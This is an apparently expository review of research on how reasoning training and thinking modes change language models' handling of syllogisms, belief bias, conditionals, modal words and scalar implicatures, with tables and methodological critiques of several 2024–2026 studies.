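A better design would group questions so that guessing rarely gets the whole group right. For example, a test could use ten versions of the teacher's remark, some in which she has marked every exam and some in which she hasn't, and count an attempt as correct only if all ten answers are right. Random guessing would succeed about once in a thousand attempts, so pass@10 by chance would be about 1%. No published comparison of base and trained models seems to have tried this for implicature.

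### A result that outsiders cannot trace

The models in these studies have between 100 million and 32 billion parameters, and people already knew the answers to most of the problems. In October 2026, much stronger systems settled an open question about 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether a set of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true" can all hold at once. With n variables, there are 2^n combinations to try. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, explains the Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, which holds that every method needs time that grows like 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero.

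The exponential time hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a 3-SAT algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, with a computer-checked proof, and others soon posted simpler versions. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude research model had found the core algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens with no human input.

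The discovery has no practical use for symbolic solvers. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. But the discovery goes well beyond any reasoning in the pass@k studies, and nobody had published such an algorithm for a model to recall.

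The proof would be a very good test of whether training creates skill. A computer can check it, so luck is no concern, and one could sample the base model to see whether it ever found the idea. In its account of how the proof came about, Anthropic does not name a base model or say which stage of training mattered, and it describes OpenAI's system, too, as an internal model. A few days before the announcement, Fortnow called the OpenAI model behind an earlier batch of proofs "unreleased" in *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Outsiders can't run the comparison unless the companies publish the base models behind these systems.

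Even with access, the test would take about 900 million tokens, for 64 attempts of 14 million tokens each. If all 64 failed, the base model's success rate could still be as high as 4.6%. A newer base model could not replace the original, because the proofs are now public and its pre-training may have included them.

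## Syllogisms about things that may not exist

Whether an argument is valid is a yes-or-no question, so sampling a model many times shows little about its logic. Researchers can instead compare which arguments a model accepts with thinking on and off. Syllogisms suit this comparison well. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, each relating two categories using "all", "no", "some" or "some are not".

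The syllogism "All hairy animals are mammals; all unicorns are hairy animals; therefore, some unicorns are mammals" is valid in traditional logic, which goes back to Aristotle and assumes that the categories have members. It is invalid in modern logic, which follows the nineteenth-century mathematician George Boole. In modern logic, "All unicorns are hairy animals" means "If anything is a unicorn, it is a hairy animal", which is true even if there are no unicorns. But "Some unicorns are mammals" means that at least one unicorn exists and is a mammal. So if there are no unicorns, both premises are true and the conclusion is false.

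Existential import is logicians' term for the assumption that the categories have members. It resembles a presupposition, since a parent who says "All my children are asleep" takes for granted that she has children. So choosing between the two logics partly means deciding whether to count what a listener would normally assume.

Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Syllogistic Probe*, used this difference to test which logic a model follows. Traditional logic recognises 24 valid forms of syllogism, and modern logic accepts 15 of them. The other nine draw a "some" conclusion from two premises that use only "all" or "no". Zang and colleagues filled the 24 forms with 100 sets of terms whose subject exists and 100 whose subject does not, in both English and Chinese, for a total of 9,600 syllogisms.

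Each model gets two scores. The traditional score is the share of syllogisms it accepts, since all 24 forms are valid in traditional logic. The modern score is the share it judges correctly by modern logic, in which 15 of the forms are valid and nine are not. A model that follows either logic perfectly therefore scores 62.5% by the other standard.

### What thinking changed

The table shows results (%) for English syllogisms about things that exist. In this experiment, each prompt began with a question about whether the three categories were empty and an instruction to keep the answer in mind.

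| Model | Accepted, 15 shared forms | Rejected, 9 traditional-only forms | Modern score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, thinking off | 100 | 0 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 94.1 | 28.8 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off, step-by-step prompt | 96.9 | 32.0 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 100 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 99.2 | 22.7 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 100 | 58.7 | 84.5 |
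| Qwen3-30B-A3B, instruct version | 100 | 96.0 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking version | 93.1 | 74.6 | 86.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general-purpose | 99.7 | 1.9 | 63.0 |

With thinking on, Qwen3-8B went from mostly accepting the nine forms to almost always rejecting them. It also became much more consistent, giving the same answer to all 100 examples of a form for 18 of the 24 forms, compared with one form when thinking was off. OpenAI's 2025 reasoning models o3 and GPT-5 scored 100% by the modern standard on the same items. Even the largest general-purpose Llama and Gemma models stayed close to the traditional pattern.

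Thinking does not always have this effect. It made little difference to the smallest Qwen3 model, which accepted most syllogisms of either kind. It had the opposite effect in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only about three billion of its 30 billion weights for each token. The thinking version accepted more of the nine forms than the instruct version did, and it wrongly rejected some of the 15. Zang and colleagues suggest that this model is close to a turning point between the two logics, where long reasoning can lead a model back to traditional judgments. But the two versions appear to have been trained separately, so other differences in training could also be responsible. The instruct version of the largest Qwen3 model already scored 99.9%, which left almost no room for thinking to improve the result.

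### What caused the shift

Zang and colleagues credit reinforcement learning, partly because two methods that need less computation had much less effect. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step, with thinking off, raised its modern score by only three points. The same prompt added one or two points for the 14- and 32-billion-weight models and lowered the 4-billion-weight model's score by seven.

Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 did no better. DeepSeek-R1 scored 88.5%, but three smaller models fine-tuned on its reasoning scored between 61.7% and 65.9%. Zang and colleagues conclude that distillation alone is not enough, though they note that they tested only a few models with one teacher.

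The Qwen3 results don't fit this explanation well. Qwen3-8B, which showed the most striking shift in the study, learned to think by distillation, like the other small Qwen3 models. Qwen3-32B, which was trained directly with reinforcement learning, shifted less. The experiment shows that Qwen3-8B's thinking mode favours the modern standard and that the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 do not. The difference could come from the teacher, the distillation method or the model being trained.

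Zang and colleagues also argue that a model's base version limits how much later training can change its behavior. The base version of Qwen3-8B rejected syllogisms in the nine forms 42.6% of the time and those in the 15 forms 16.4% of the time, so it already treated the two groups somewhat differently. The base version of Llama 3 8B rejected both groups about 85% of the time, which suggests that it usually answered "invalid" regardless of the form.

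But a model can start with almost no sign of the modern standard and still come to follow it. Counting only the answers that the scoring program could apparently read, the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B rejected 3.2% of the nine forms. Its instruct version rejected 96%. Zang and colleagues accept that the base model's influence is strong but not absolute.

### Better logic or a different convention?

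Every syllogism in the test is valid in traditional logic, so a model that always answers "valid" gets a traditional score of 100% and is perfectly consistent. Qwen3-0.6B did this with thinking off, so its results are not evidence that it understood any of the arguments.

Datasets that include invalid syllogisms can help to show whether a model judges validity or tends to accept syllogisms regardless. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026) tested 14 models on 76 valid and 84 invalid syllogisms. Judging by its reported precision and recall, Gemma 3 27B accepted more than half of the invalid ones. The model also accepted 96.5% of the English syllogisms about existing things in the test by Zang and colleagues, but much of this apparent traditional logic is probably just a tendency to agree.

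Qwen3-8B did better on this kind of check. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested it on syllogisms, 58% of which were invalid. Answering directly, it rejected 80% of the invalid syllogisms with true conclusions and 95% of those with false conclusions. So when Qwen3-8B accepts the nine forms with thinking off, it probably assumes that the categories have members.

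A bias toward answering "valid" or toward answering "invalid" also can't explain the result with thinking on, because the model accepted all of the 15 forms and rejected nearly all of the nine. However, a model could get a perfect modern score on this test just by rejecting any syllogism that draws a "some" conclusion from two premises without "some". This rule is correct in modern logic, and a model could have learned it from textbooks. A high score therefore shows that a model follows the modern convention, but not that it worked out why the nine forms fail.

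The prompt also affects which convention a model follows. Without the opening question about empty categories, Qwen3-8B's modern score rose from 66.3% with thinking off to 87.1% with thinking on, so the question accounts for about ten points of the later 97.7%. The question also makes the scoring odd, because five of the nine forms need only the assumption that the subject exists to be valid in modern logic. If a model decides that the subject exists, keeps that in mind as instructed and accepts the conclusion, its reasoning is sound in modern logic too, but its answer is wrong under the modern score.

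Some models get this backwards, accepting the inference more often when the subject does not exist. In English, Gemini 3 Pro rejected the nine forms 97.3% of the time when the subject existed and 4.2% of the time when it did not. Zang and colleagues think counterexamples are harder to find when a category has no actual members. A model might also treat a fictional category as having members within its story.

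The clearest evidence that the shift is a convention comes from comparing two datasets. Bertolazzi and colleagues assumed existential import, the rule in traditional logic that every category has members. Their syllogisms cover all 64 possible pairs of premises, 27 of which have a valid conclusion under that assumption. Five of the 27 have no valid conclusion without it, including the pair in "All canines are cats, all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats". So roughly a fifth or more of the valid items depend on existential import.

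When Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, it accepted about 96% of the valid items, so it must have accepted at least three-quarters of those that depend on existential import. In the test by Zang and colleagues, it rejected 94% of such syllogisms with thinking on, and 66% when the opening question was left out. Familiar categories such as dogs, and the different prompt wording, may have been enough to make the model assume again that the categories have members.

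Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) tested the role of convention more directly in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* They wrote 200 short arguments, some of which are valid in formal logic but strange in ordinary conversation. One starts from the fact that 2 + 2 does not equal 5 and concludes that if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside. Formal logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false, and by the same convention modern logic counts "All unicorns are hairy" as true when there are no unicorns. The four reasoning models accepted nearly all arguments of this kind. The three general-purpose models accepted most of them, but less uniformly.

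When told to use strict formal logic and ignore conversational interpretations, two of the three general-purpose models matched the reasoning models, while the third, Llama 3.3 70B, moved only part of the way toward them. So those two could apply the formal standard when asked, and differed from the reasoning models mainly in their default behavior.

The reasoning models were less flexible in the other direction, when told to judge as people ordinarily would. Where the formal and everyday answers conflicted, OpenAI's gpt-oss models still gave the formal one about as often as the everyday one. The everyday answers came from experts in logic rather than a survey of ordinary speakers, so they may not closely match most people's judgements. The reasoning models' greater tendency to give formal answers is in the same direction as the shift toward literal readings of "some" and "or" in models with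 reasoning training.

Anyone who builds an ordinary benchmark also has to choose a convention. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) assumes that every category has members and notes that this choice changes some of the correct answers. The convention can also matter for systems that use a solver. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system that translates syllogisms into first-order logic and gives them to a theorem prover. A prover that receives only the literal translation will reject all nine traditional forms. If the answer key is traditional, the system has to add a premise that the categories have members, or these correct deductions will be marked wrong.

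### Believable conclusions

A model can also go wrong by judging the conclusion instead of the argument. One example is the argument that everything with an engine needs oil and cars need oil, so cars have engines. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, since bicycles need oil too but have no engines. People often accept arguments like this one, a tendency psychologists call belief bias.

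Zang and colleagues couldn't measure this bias because they had no invalid syllogisms. Bertolazzi and colleagues used 1,280 syllogisms, half meant to have true conclusions and half false ones. For valid and invalid syllogisms separately, they took the model's accuracy when the truth of the conclusion pointed to the right answer and subtracted its accuracy when the truth pointed to the wrong one. They then averaged the two differences. A model that judged only the logic would score zero. The table gives the bias in percentage points when the models answered directly and when they reasoned first.

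| Model | Reasoning training? | Direct answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | No | 41.8 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | No | 34.8 | 9.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | No | 12.9 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | No | 18.2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 19.4 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 21.8 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 6.3 | 6.4 |

Reasoning before answering nearly removed the bias in the smaller Qwen3 models and raised accuracy, from 86.0% to 96.3% for Qwen3-8B. But the same thing happened in the Gemma models, which had no reasoning training, when they were prompted to reason in steps. Qwen3-32B had little bias to begin with, and reasoning didn't reduce it. When the models answered directly, the smaller Qwen3 models were about as biased as the Gemma models. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from writing out the reasoning, and general-purpose models can get much of it through a prompt.

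For the smallest models, the size of the effect depends on the prompt. Qwen3-4B's bias after reasoning varied widely across three versions of the instructions, and with some versions, both Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5 7B mostly answered without any reasoning steps.

*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports weaker results for step-by-step prompting. The written reasoning often kept the bias of the direct answer, even though the prompt told the model to ignore how plausible the statements were. In one case, the model let the fact that birds are not cows influence its verdict on the logic. Responses were limited to 512 tokens, which may have left too little room for checking. The models may also have been more prone to the bias than those Bertolazzi and colleagues tested.

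Poddar and colleagues found no overall difference between step-by-step and direct prompts. But their step-by-step prompt still asked for a one-word reply, so general-purpose models may not have written any reasoning.

They also found a case in which thinking seems to make belief bias much worse. They measured bias as accuracy on syllogisms where logic and belief agree, minus accuracy where the two conflict. Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model, had a bias of +28.0 points in its thinking version and −7.9 in its instruct version.

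Most of that gap probably comes from the thinking version answering "incorrect" most of the time, rather than from belief. It accepted only 42.8% of the valid syllogisms. In this dataset, 64 of the 82 syllogisms where logic and belief agree are invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 where they conflict. A model that always answered "incorrect" would therefore show a bias of +52 points, and one that always answered "correct" would show −52.

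It is less clear why the thinking version rejected so many valid syllogisms, though it accepted 99.5% of the 15 forms in English in the test by Zang and colleagues. The modern convention is probably not the cause, since Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly favours it and still accepted 98.6% of the valid syllogisms that Poddar and colleagues used. Some responses may have ended before the model gave an answer. When Poddar and colleagues sampled several responses, they counted a tie as "invalid", and a set of responses with no readable answers would be a tie.

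The models with the highest accuracy in that study had almost no belief bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-20b, all reasoning models, were right more than 99% of the time and had a belief bias of +0.8 to +1.4 points. The study didn't include versions of these models without reasoning training, so it can't show how much the training contributed to these results.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the source of the bias in the models' internal activity. They found one direction in that activity that separates "valid" from "invalid" and another that separates "true" from "false". The two directions were similar, and shifting a model's activity along the "true" direction could make it call an argument valid. Reasoning before answering reduced the bias but did not make the two directions less similar.

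They reduced the bias without step-by-step reasoning by shifting Qwen2.5 32B's activity away from the pattern it shows when judging truth. Its bias fell from 34.8 points to 7.2, slightly lower than with reasoning. But its accuracy barely changed, at about 82%, compared with 94.6% after reasoning.

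## Conditional sentences put to 25 models and 313 people

Everyday "if" sentences, much like syllogisms about unicorns, raise the question of what to conclude when the condition is false. Listeners' answers depend on the sentence. After "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50", most people assume that they won't get the money if they don't mow. After "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven", they tend to assume that the pizza is there whether or not they're hungry.

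Linguists call the lawn inference conditional perfection. It works much like the inference from "some" to "not all". A speaker who would also pay for a clean car could have mentioned the car, so the listener takes mowing to be the only way to earn the money. The speaker can cancel the inference by adding "and you'll get $50 if you wash the car, too".

The pizza sentence is a biscuit conditional, named after the philosopher J. L. Austin's example "If you're hungry, there are biscuits on the sideboard". The biscuits are there whether or not the listener is hungry. According to *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021), listeners would find such a sentence surprising if they read it as an ordinary conditional, so they look for another reason why the speaker said "if". Usually the reason is that the food matters only to someone who is hungry.

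Logic textbooks define "if" by a truth table, in which "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. By this definition, the promise "If you mow the lawn, I'll pay you" is true when nobody mows the lawn, whether or not the speaker pays.

| How the listener reads "if" | Nobody mowed the lawn. Did the speaker pay? | Nobody is hungry. Is there pizza? |
|---|---|---|
| Truth table | Can't tell | Can't tell |
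| "Only if" | No | No |
| The two halves are independent | Yes | Yes |

A typical listener gives the lawn sentence the "only if" reading and the pizza sentence the independent reading. Morosi and colleagues tested whether language models make the same distinction.

### What people and models answered

They wrote 54 test items in each of four languages: Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. Half contained conditionals like the lawn sentence, which they call standard, and half contained biscuit conditionals. In the 18 critical items, the condition was false, so the answer depended on how the reader interpreted "if". In the other 36, the controls, the condition was true and the context determined the answer.

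In one critical item, Mary had said that Paul would get €50 if he mowed the lawn, but the lawn is still unmowed and the flowers need watering. The question is whether, based on what Mary says, Paul got €50. Morosi and colleagues counted "no" as the target answer for standard conditionals and "yes" for biscuit conditionals.

Each of the 313 participants typed answers to a third of the items in their native language. The 25 models answered every item in all four languages, from the same text and with no extra instructions.

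People gave the target answer for standard conditionals more than 88% of the time and for biscuit conditionals 57% of the time. An earlier English study found 82% and 58%. Models did as well as people on the controls but much worse on the critical items, where their estimated odds of giving the target answer were about 33 times lower.

Each model was given 36 critical items of each kind across the four languages. Llama 3.3 70B gave the target answer on 35 standard items and six biscuit items. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it on four standard items and one biscuit item. Falcon 7B, which tended to answer yes to everything, gave it on two standard items and 17 biscuit items. Results barely differed between languages, although some models replied to Catalan questions in Spanish or English.

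Morosi and colleagues found that 12 models closely followed the truth table and eight read every conditional as "only if". The other five did neither consistently. They conclude that models are good at logic but, unlike people, mostly fail to adapt their reading to the sentence.

The result for biscuit conditionals calls for some caution because only a small majority of people gave the target answer. The items may have made the biscuit reading harder to get. Austin's speaker is offering food to a listener who may be hungry, but in the pizza item Mary is talking about John, who has just been described as not hungry, so she has no obvious reason to mention the pizza.

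### Does reasoning training really make no difference?

Morosi and colleagues report mean accuracies of 0.638 for generative models (their term for general-purpose models), 0.653 for hybrid models, which can run with thinking on or off, and 0.648 for reasoning models. Adding the type of training to their statistical model did not improve its fit. But these averages appear to include the controls, which make up two-thirds of the items. Llama 3.3 has a reported mean of 0.833 but averaged 0.57 on the critical items.

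Pooling the items this way hides most of the difference between strategies. This is what a model would score if it got every control right:

| Behaviour on the critical items | Standard | Biscuit | Mean over all 54 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "can't tell" | 0 | 0 | 0.667 |
| Always "only if" | 1 | 0 | 0.833 |
| Same rates as people | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.908 |

A model that never drew either inference would therefore beat all three reported averages.

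Two models also distort the comparison. DistilBERT scored zero overall, even on the controls. Its developers trained it to copy out the part of a passage that answers a question, so it couldn't really answer yes or no. Without it, the mean for the ten models labelled simply "generative" rises from 0.638 to about 0.71. GPT-4o-mini, which the study mislabels as a reasoning model, read conditionals as "only if" and so probably scored about 0.83. Moving it to the generative group puts that group's mean at about 0.72 and the reasoning models' at about 0.63. If both groups did equally well on the controls, that gap would equal nearly 30 points on the critical items.

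The two reading strategies show the difference more directly. This table counts GPT-4o-mini as a general-purpose model:

| Type of model | Truth table | "Only if" | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose (11) | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Hybrid (6) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Reasoning (8) | 6 | 0 | 2 |

None of the reasoning models consistently read "if" as "only if", while more than half of the general-purpose models did. The study's own data therefore suggest that reasoning models stay closer to strict logic than general-purpose models do.

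The statistical test was also poorly suited to finding this. Morosi and colleagues let the effect of item type vary between people and models, and so found that the two differed mainly on the critical items. For training type, they report only a test of its overall effect on accuracy, which could easily miss a difference confined to a third of the items.

The researchers sorted people's replies into true, false and undetermined, but models' replies only into true and false. The paper doesn't explain how they scored a model's reply that it couldn't tell, which is the strictly logical answer. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had given only yes-or-no answers, its scores would mean it claimed that people like Paul did get the money in 32 of 36 cases, and that things like the pizza were missing in 35 of 36. No reading of "if" produces that pattern, so it almost certainly said that it couldn't tell and the researchers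 marked this as wrong.

The question's opening, "Based on what Mary says", may even encourage that answer. A model can therefore score low on the critical items because it accepts only what strictly follows, rather than because it reasons badly, though it still misses the conclusion that most people draw about the lawn.

Even with these corrections, the study can't show that reasoning training caused the difference, because the models vary in many other ways. GPT-4o followed the truth table while the smaller GPT-4o-mini used "only if", and neither is a reasoning model. Most models in the truth-table group are large and recent, while the "only if" group includes the much smaller Mistral 7B.

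### Whether the hybrid models were thinking

Morosi and colleagues do not report whether the hybrid models ran with reasoning on. That probably depended on the service that hosted each model. They ran the three Claude models through OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models. According to OpenRouter's *Reasoning Tokens*, Anthropic's models reason only if the request includes a setting that turns reasoning on. If the researchers left it out, all three answered without reasoning, including Claude Opus 4, which the study lists as a reasoning model.

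They ran DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.6, two other hybrids, through another service, Ollama, which uses each model's default thinking setting when a request doesn't specify one. That default can differ between services. Google Cloud's *Thinking for open models* lists it as off for DeepSeek-V3.1, while Ollama's command-line program turned thinking on by default in 2025. Much of this documentation may have changed since the tests in October and November 2025.

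All three Claude models kept to the truth table. If they were not thinking, their strictness didn't depend on writing out a chain of thought, much as the Olmo 3 models moved towards the literal reading of "some" even when they answered directly. The study would then be comparing models with different training histories, and would provide little evidence about the effect of thinking.

### Conditionals and modal words in earlier models

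*Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang, 2024) tested 29 general-purpose models on inferences with "if", "might" and "must", before reasoning models were common. On inferences whose validity nobody disputes, the best model, Llama 3.1 405B, scored 89.5% when it answered directly. Step-by-step prompting raised the scores of all 29 models, by about 10 points on average. The strongest gained only a few points, while the small Mistral 7B gained 21.

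Holliday and colleagues argue that the truth table is a bad standard for judging "if" in ordinary language. Under the truth table, "She will fail if she studies hard" is false only of a student who studies hard and passes. So "No student will fail if she studies hard" would absurdly imply that every student studies hard.

The models they tested mostly did not follow the truth table either. The truth table allows the inference from "If the match is struck, it will light" to "If the match is soaked in water and then struck, it will light", but most models rejected it. The result also shows that a model that answers "can't tell" to the lawn question isn't necessarily using the truth table, because on most theories of "if", a promise about mowing strictly implies nothing about an unmowed lawn.

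Models had more trouble when the conditionals included "must". Suppose you don't know whether Fido is inside or outside. You can agree that if he isn't inside, he must be outside. You can also deny that he must be outside, since he might be inside. But it doesn't follow that he is inside. Many models accepted arguments of this form, apparently because the arguments resemble the valid form "if A then B; not B; so not A".

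When the researchers replaced "it's not the case that he must" with the equivalent "he might not", some of the same models rejected the argument. Even GPT-4 models gave inconsistent answers to a closely related pair of arguments using "or", with or without step-by-step prompting.

Nearly all the models also accepted that if the keys might be upstairs and might be downstairs, they might be in both places at once. These mistakes are harder to explain as a choice of convention, because the conclusion doesn't follow on any reasonable reading.

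Step-by-step prompting was less useful in a later experiment on obligations and permissions, in which Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested five general-purpose models (*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*). On one-step inferences, it raised GPT-4o's score from 84.2% to 85.3% and lowered Phi-4's from 82.5% to 78.6%. On two-premise arguments about obligations, it raised GPT-4o's score from 78.3% to 85.9%. This fits the earlier finding that written steps help more when a problem has intermediate results to track.

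Some of the errors in that experiment are disagreements about meaning. When told that you must look after your health, GPT-4o would not conclude that you "can choose to" do so. The researchers marked this as wrong, because whatever is obligatory is also permitted. But "you can choose to" normally carries the implicature that you can also choose not to, and GPT-4o gave that as its reason.

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, found a related problem with "probably". They gave 29 newer models 14,320 questions, with thinking off wherever possible. They scored each model separately on questions where the correct answer was "yes" and questions where it was "no", then took the lower score. A model that always gives the same answer gets zero, and random guessing gets about 0.5. Only nine models beat 0.5, and the best,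 Gemma 4 31B, reached 0.675.

The wording of the questions explains part of this. Average accuracy was 29.2% on questions worded "Does it not follow that...?", compared with 49% to 58% on other negative wordings. The correct answer was "no" if the conclusion did follow, but in conversation, people who think a conclusion follows would usually answer "yes". Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 each scored at least 60 points lower on the "Does it not follow" wording than on the other negative ones.

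Three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models scored near the bottom. The 32-billion-weight version scored 0.218 and answered "yes" to almost everything. The smallest gave no clear yes or no in 61.5% of its replies. These models learned to reason at length before answering, so turning that reasoning off may have left them with an unfamiliar task, as it seems to have done with the Olmo 3 Think models. Their scores are therefore weak evidence about how reasoning training affects logic.

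### Reasoning models and what "may" suggests

The most direct newer comparison is the 2026 study by Ozeki and colleagues, which tests statements about permission and possibility as well as conditionals. Its reasoning models accepted almost any "if" statement with a false first half. The four reasoning models and the three general-purpose models were all perfect on simple conditional arguments such as "If it rains, the ground is wet; the ground is not wet; so it isn't raining". The two groups differed when formal logic and everyday interpretation gave different answers. The table shows how often (%) models gave the everyday answer.

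| Inference | Everyday answer | Reasoning models | General-purpose, step by step | General-purpose, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You may have cake or fruit, so you may have cake | Yes | 36.3 | 80.0 | 95.0 |
| It might be raining or snowing, so it might be raining | Yes | 58.8 | 96.7 | 100 |
| You may take the train, so you may also not take it | Yes | 16.3 | 38.3 | 53.3 |
| It might be raining, so it might not be | Yes | 2.5 | 41.7 | 61.7 |
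| You must tell the truth, so you must tell the truth or lie | No | 12.5 | 50.0 | 3.3 |

The third and fourth rows are scalar implicatures. "May" is weaker than "must", so a listener who hears "You may take the train" infers that you don't have to. Reasoning models rarely accepted these inferences, and step-by-step prompting made general-purpose models accept them less often. Writing out the reasoning seems to push models towards the formal answer on permission and possibility, although it had the opposite effect on the last row.

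The general-purpose models' high scores for direct answers partly reflect poor judgement. When answering directly, they correctly rejected "It is raining, so it is raining and it is cold" only 56.7% of the time. With step-by-step prompting, they rejected it 88.3% of the time, so the step-by-step column gives a fairer comparison with the reasoning models.

The study includes two pairs of models, each pair built on the same base model, which removes some of the differences that complicate the comparison by Morosi and colleagues. On the 120 items where the formal and everyday answers conflicted, the thinking version of Qwen3-30B-A3B gave the formal answer to 72%, and the instruct version with step-by-step prompting gave it to 32%. For Olmo 3.1 32B, the figures were 67% and 34%. The Olmo result may understate the effect of reasoning training if the Instruct model also received some, as its Olmo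 3 predecessor did.

The difference largely disappeared when Ozeki and colleagues told the models to answer as people ordinarily would. The thinking versions of Qwen3 and Olmo then gave the everyday answer about 75% of the time, compared with 80% for Qwen3's instruct version and 64% for Olmo's. In these two families, reasoning training seems to have changed the models' default interpretation but left them able to use the other when asked.

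## Some and or, read with thinking on and off

Ozeki and colleagues compared thinking and instruct versions of the same base model, but the two versions had been trained differently. Kou and colleagues kept each model's weights fixed and changed only how long it reasoned before answering. They recorded whether it took "some" to imply "not all" and "or" to imply "not both". In most of their models, thinking made literal readings more common, but the same models usually got better at presuppositions and indirect answers.

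### Why thinking could push either way

Linguists have long disagreed about how people infer "not all" from "some". Stephen Levinson defended the default account, in which listeners make this inference automatically when they hear "some", then cancel it if it conflicts with the context. In the effort account, part of Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory, listeners start with the literal meaning and use extra mental effort to add "not all" only when it makes the sentence more informative.

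The two accounts predict different response times. If "not all" comes first, people who end up with the literal reading should take at least as long as everyone else, but if it takes effort, the people who reach it should be slower. Bott and Noveck (2004), in *Some utterances are underinformative*, tested this with sentences such as "Some elephants are mammals", which is true on the literal reading but false on the enriched one because all elephants are mammals. Participants were slower and less accurate when told to read "some" as "some but not all" than as "some and possibly all". Without instructions about "some", the people who answered "false" took longest. The less time people had to respond, the fewer of them drew the inference.

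These results favour the effort account, but the debate continues. *Scalar implicatures* (Marty and Chemla, 2013) reports that later researchers suggested "some but not all" may simply be harder to check, which would also explain the delay. In *The Realization of Scalar Inferences*, Politzer-Ahles and Fiorentino (2013) timed people reading short stories. Context influenced whether readers drew the inference, but there was no sign that drawing it slowed them down.

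Experimenters can treat a reasoning model's thinking as effort that they control. On the effort account, more thinking should produce more enriched readings of every kind. On the default account, a model that uses its thinking to check what strictly follows should cancel "not all". It should interpret replies like Barb's as well as before or better, since their meaning comes from the context and not from a particular word. Kou and colleagues also considered that thinking might strengthen whichever reading a model already favours, in which case the effect would change direction as models become more capable.

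### How the experiment works

A typical question gives the model a speaker's sentence, "Some teenagers criticize Guy", and a second statement, "Not all teenagers criticize Guy". It then asks, "Would you conclude that the speaker believes the second statement is true?" The model picks a letter for yes or no, and the order of the options changes from trial to trial. "Yes" reflects the enriched reading and "no" the literal one. Other questions cover pairs of adjectives such as "good" and "excellent", presuppositions, metaphors and indirect answers.

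The main measure is the share of answers in which the model takes the enriched reading, excluding answers in which it commits to neither reading. Kou and colleagues subtract the share with thinking off from the share with thinking on. When only one interpretation is correct, as with indirect answers, the share is the model's accuracy.

The second measure compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers:

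log-odds = log (probability of the enriched answer ÷ probability of the literal answer)

A value of zero means the model has no preference, and each increase of about 0.7 doubles the odds of the enriched answer. This measure can detect changes too small to alter the model's answer.

To see when the reading changes, Kou and colleagues cut off the model's finished reasoning text at successive points up to 2,048 tokens and asked for an answer each time. In one example, the reasoning is about whether "Some elephants are mammals" describes the facts well. The text has reached yes and begun to consider no when it is cut off, and the model answers yes. The method shows which answer a model gives if it has to stop at that point, but not what interpretation, if any, it holds internally.

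### Most models become more literal

The table shows the percentage-point change that thinking made in enriched readings or, in the last column, in accuracy. An asterisk marks a change whose 95% confidence interval includes zero. The comparison is between thinking on and off for Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude, and between the highest and lowest reasoning effort for gpt-oss and GPT-5. The distilled Llama model and Olmo 3 Think have no switch for thinking, so the researchers inserted an empty reasoning block.

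| Model | "Some" | "Or" | Pairs like "good" and "excellent" | Indirect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 | +5.5 | +6.5* |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 | +4.0 | +2.5* |
| gpt-oss-20b | −30.8 | −24.7 | −0.3* | +3.2* |
| Llama 8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | −50.0 | −57.6 | −32.9 | +26.0 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | −11.5 | −1.0* | +6.0 | +6.0* |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 | +7.5 | +6.2* |
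| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +8.9 | +1.9* | +41.7 | +10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6* | +20.8 | +2.5* |

For the open models, these figures come from only 26 to 33 sentences per word, so Kou and colleagues retested many of those models with 300. Qwen3-8B took "some" to mean "not all" 38.8% of the time without thinking and 1.1% with it. For a rough comparison with people, *Development of Quantitative and Temporal Scalar Implicatures in a Felicity Judgment Task* cites a survey of ten experiments in which the average rate was 56.5% for "some" and 35% for "or". *Do Languages Have Exclusive Disjunctions?* found that human rates can differ widely between expressions for "or", even within one language.

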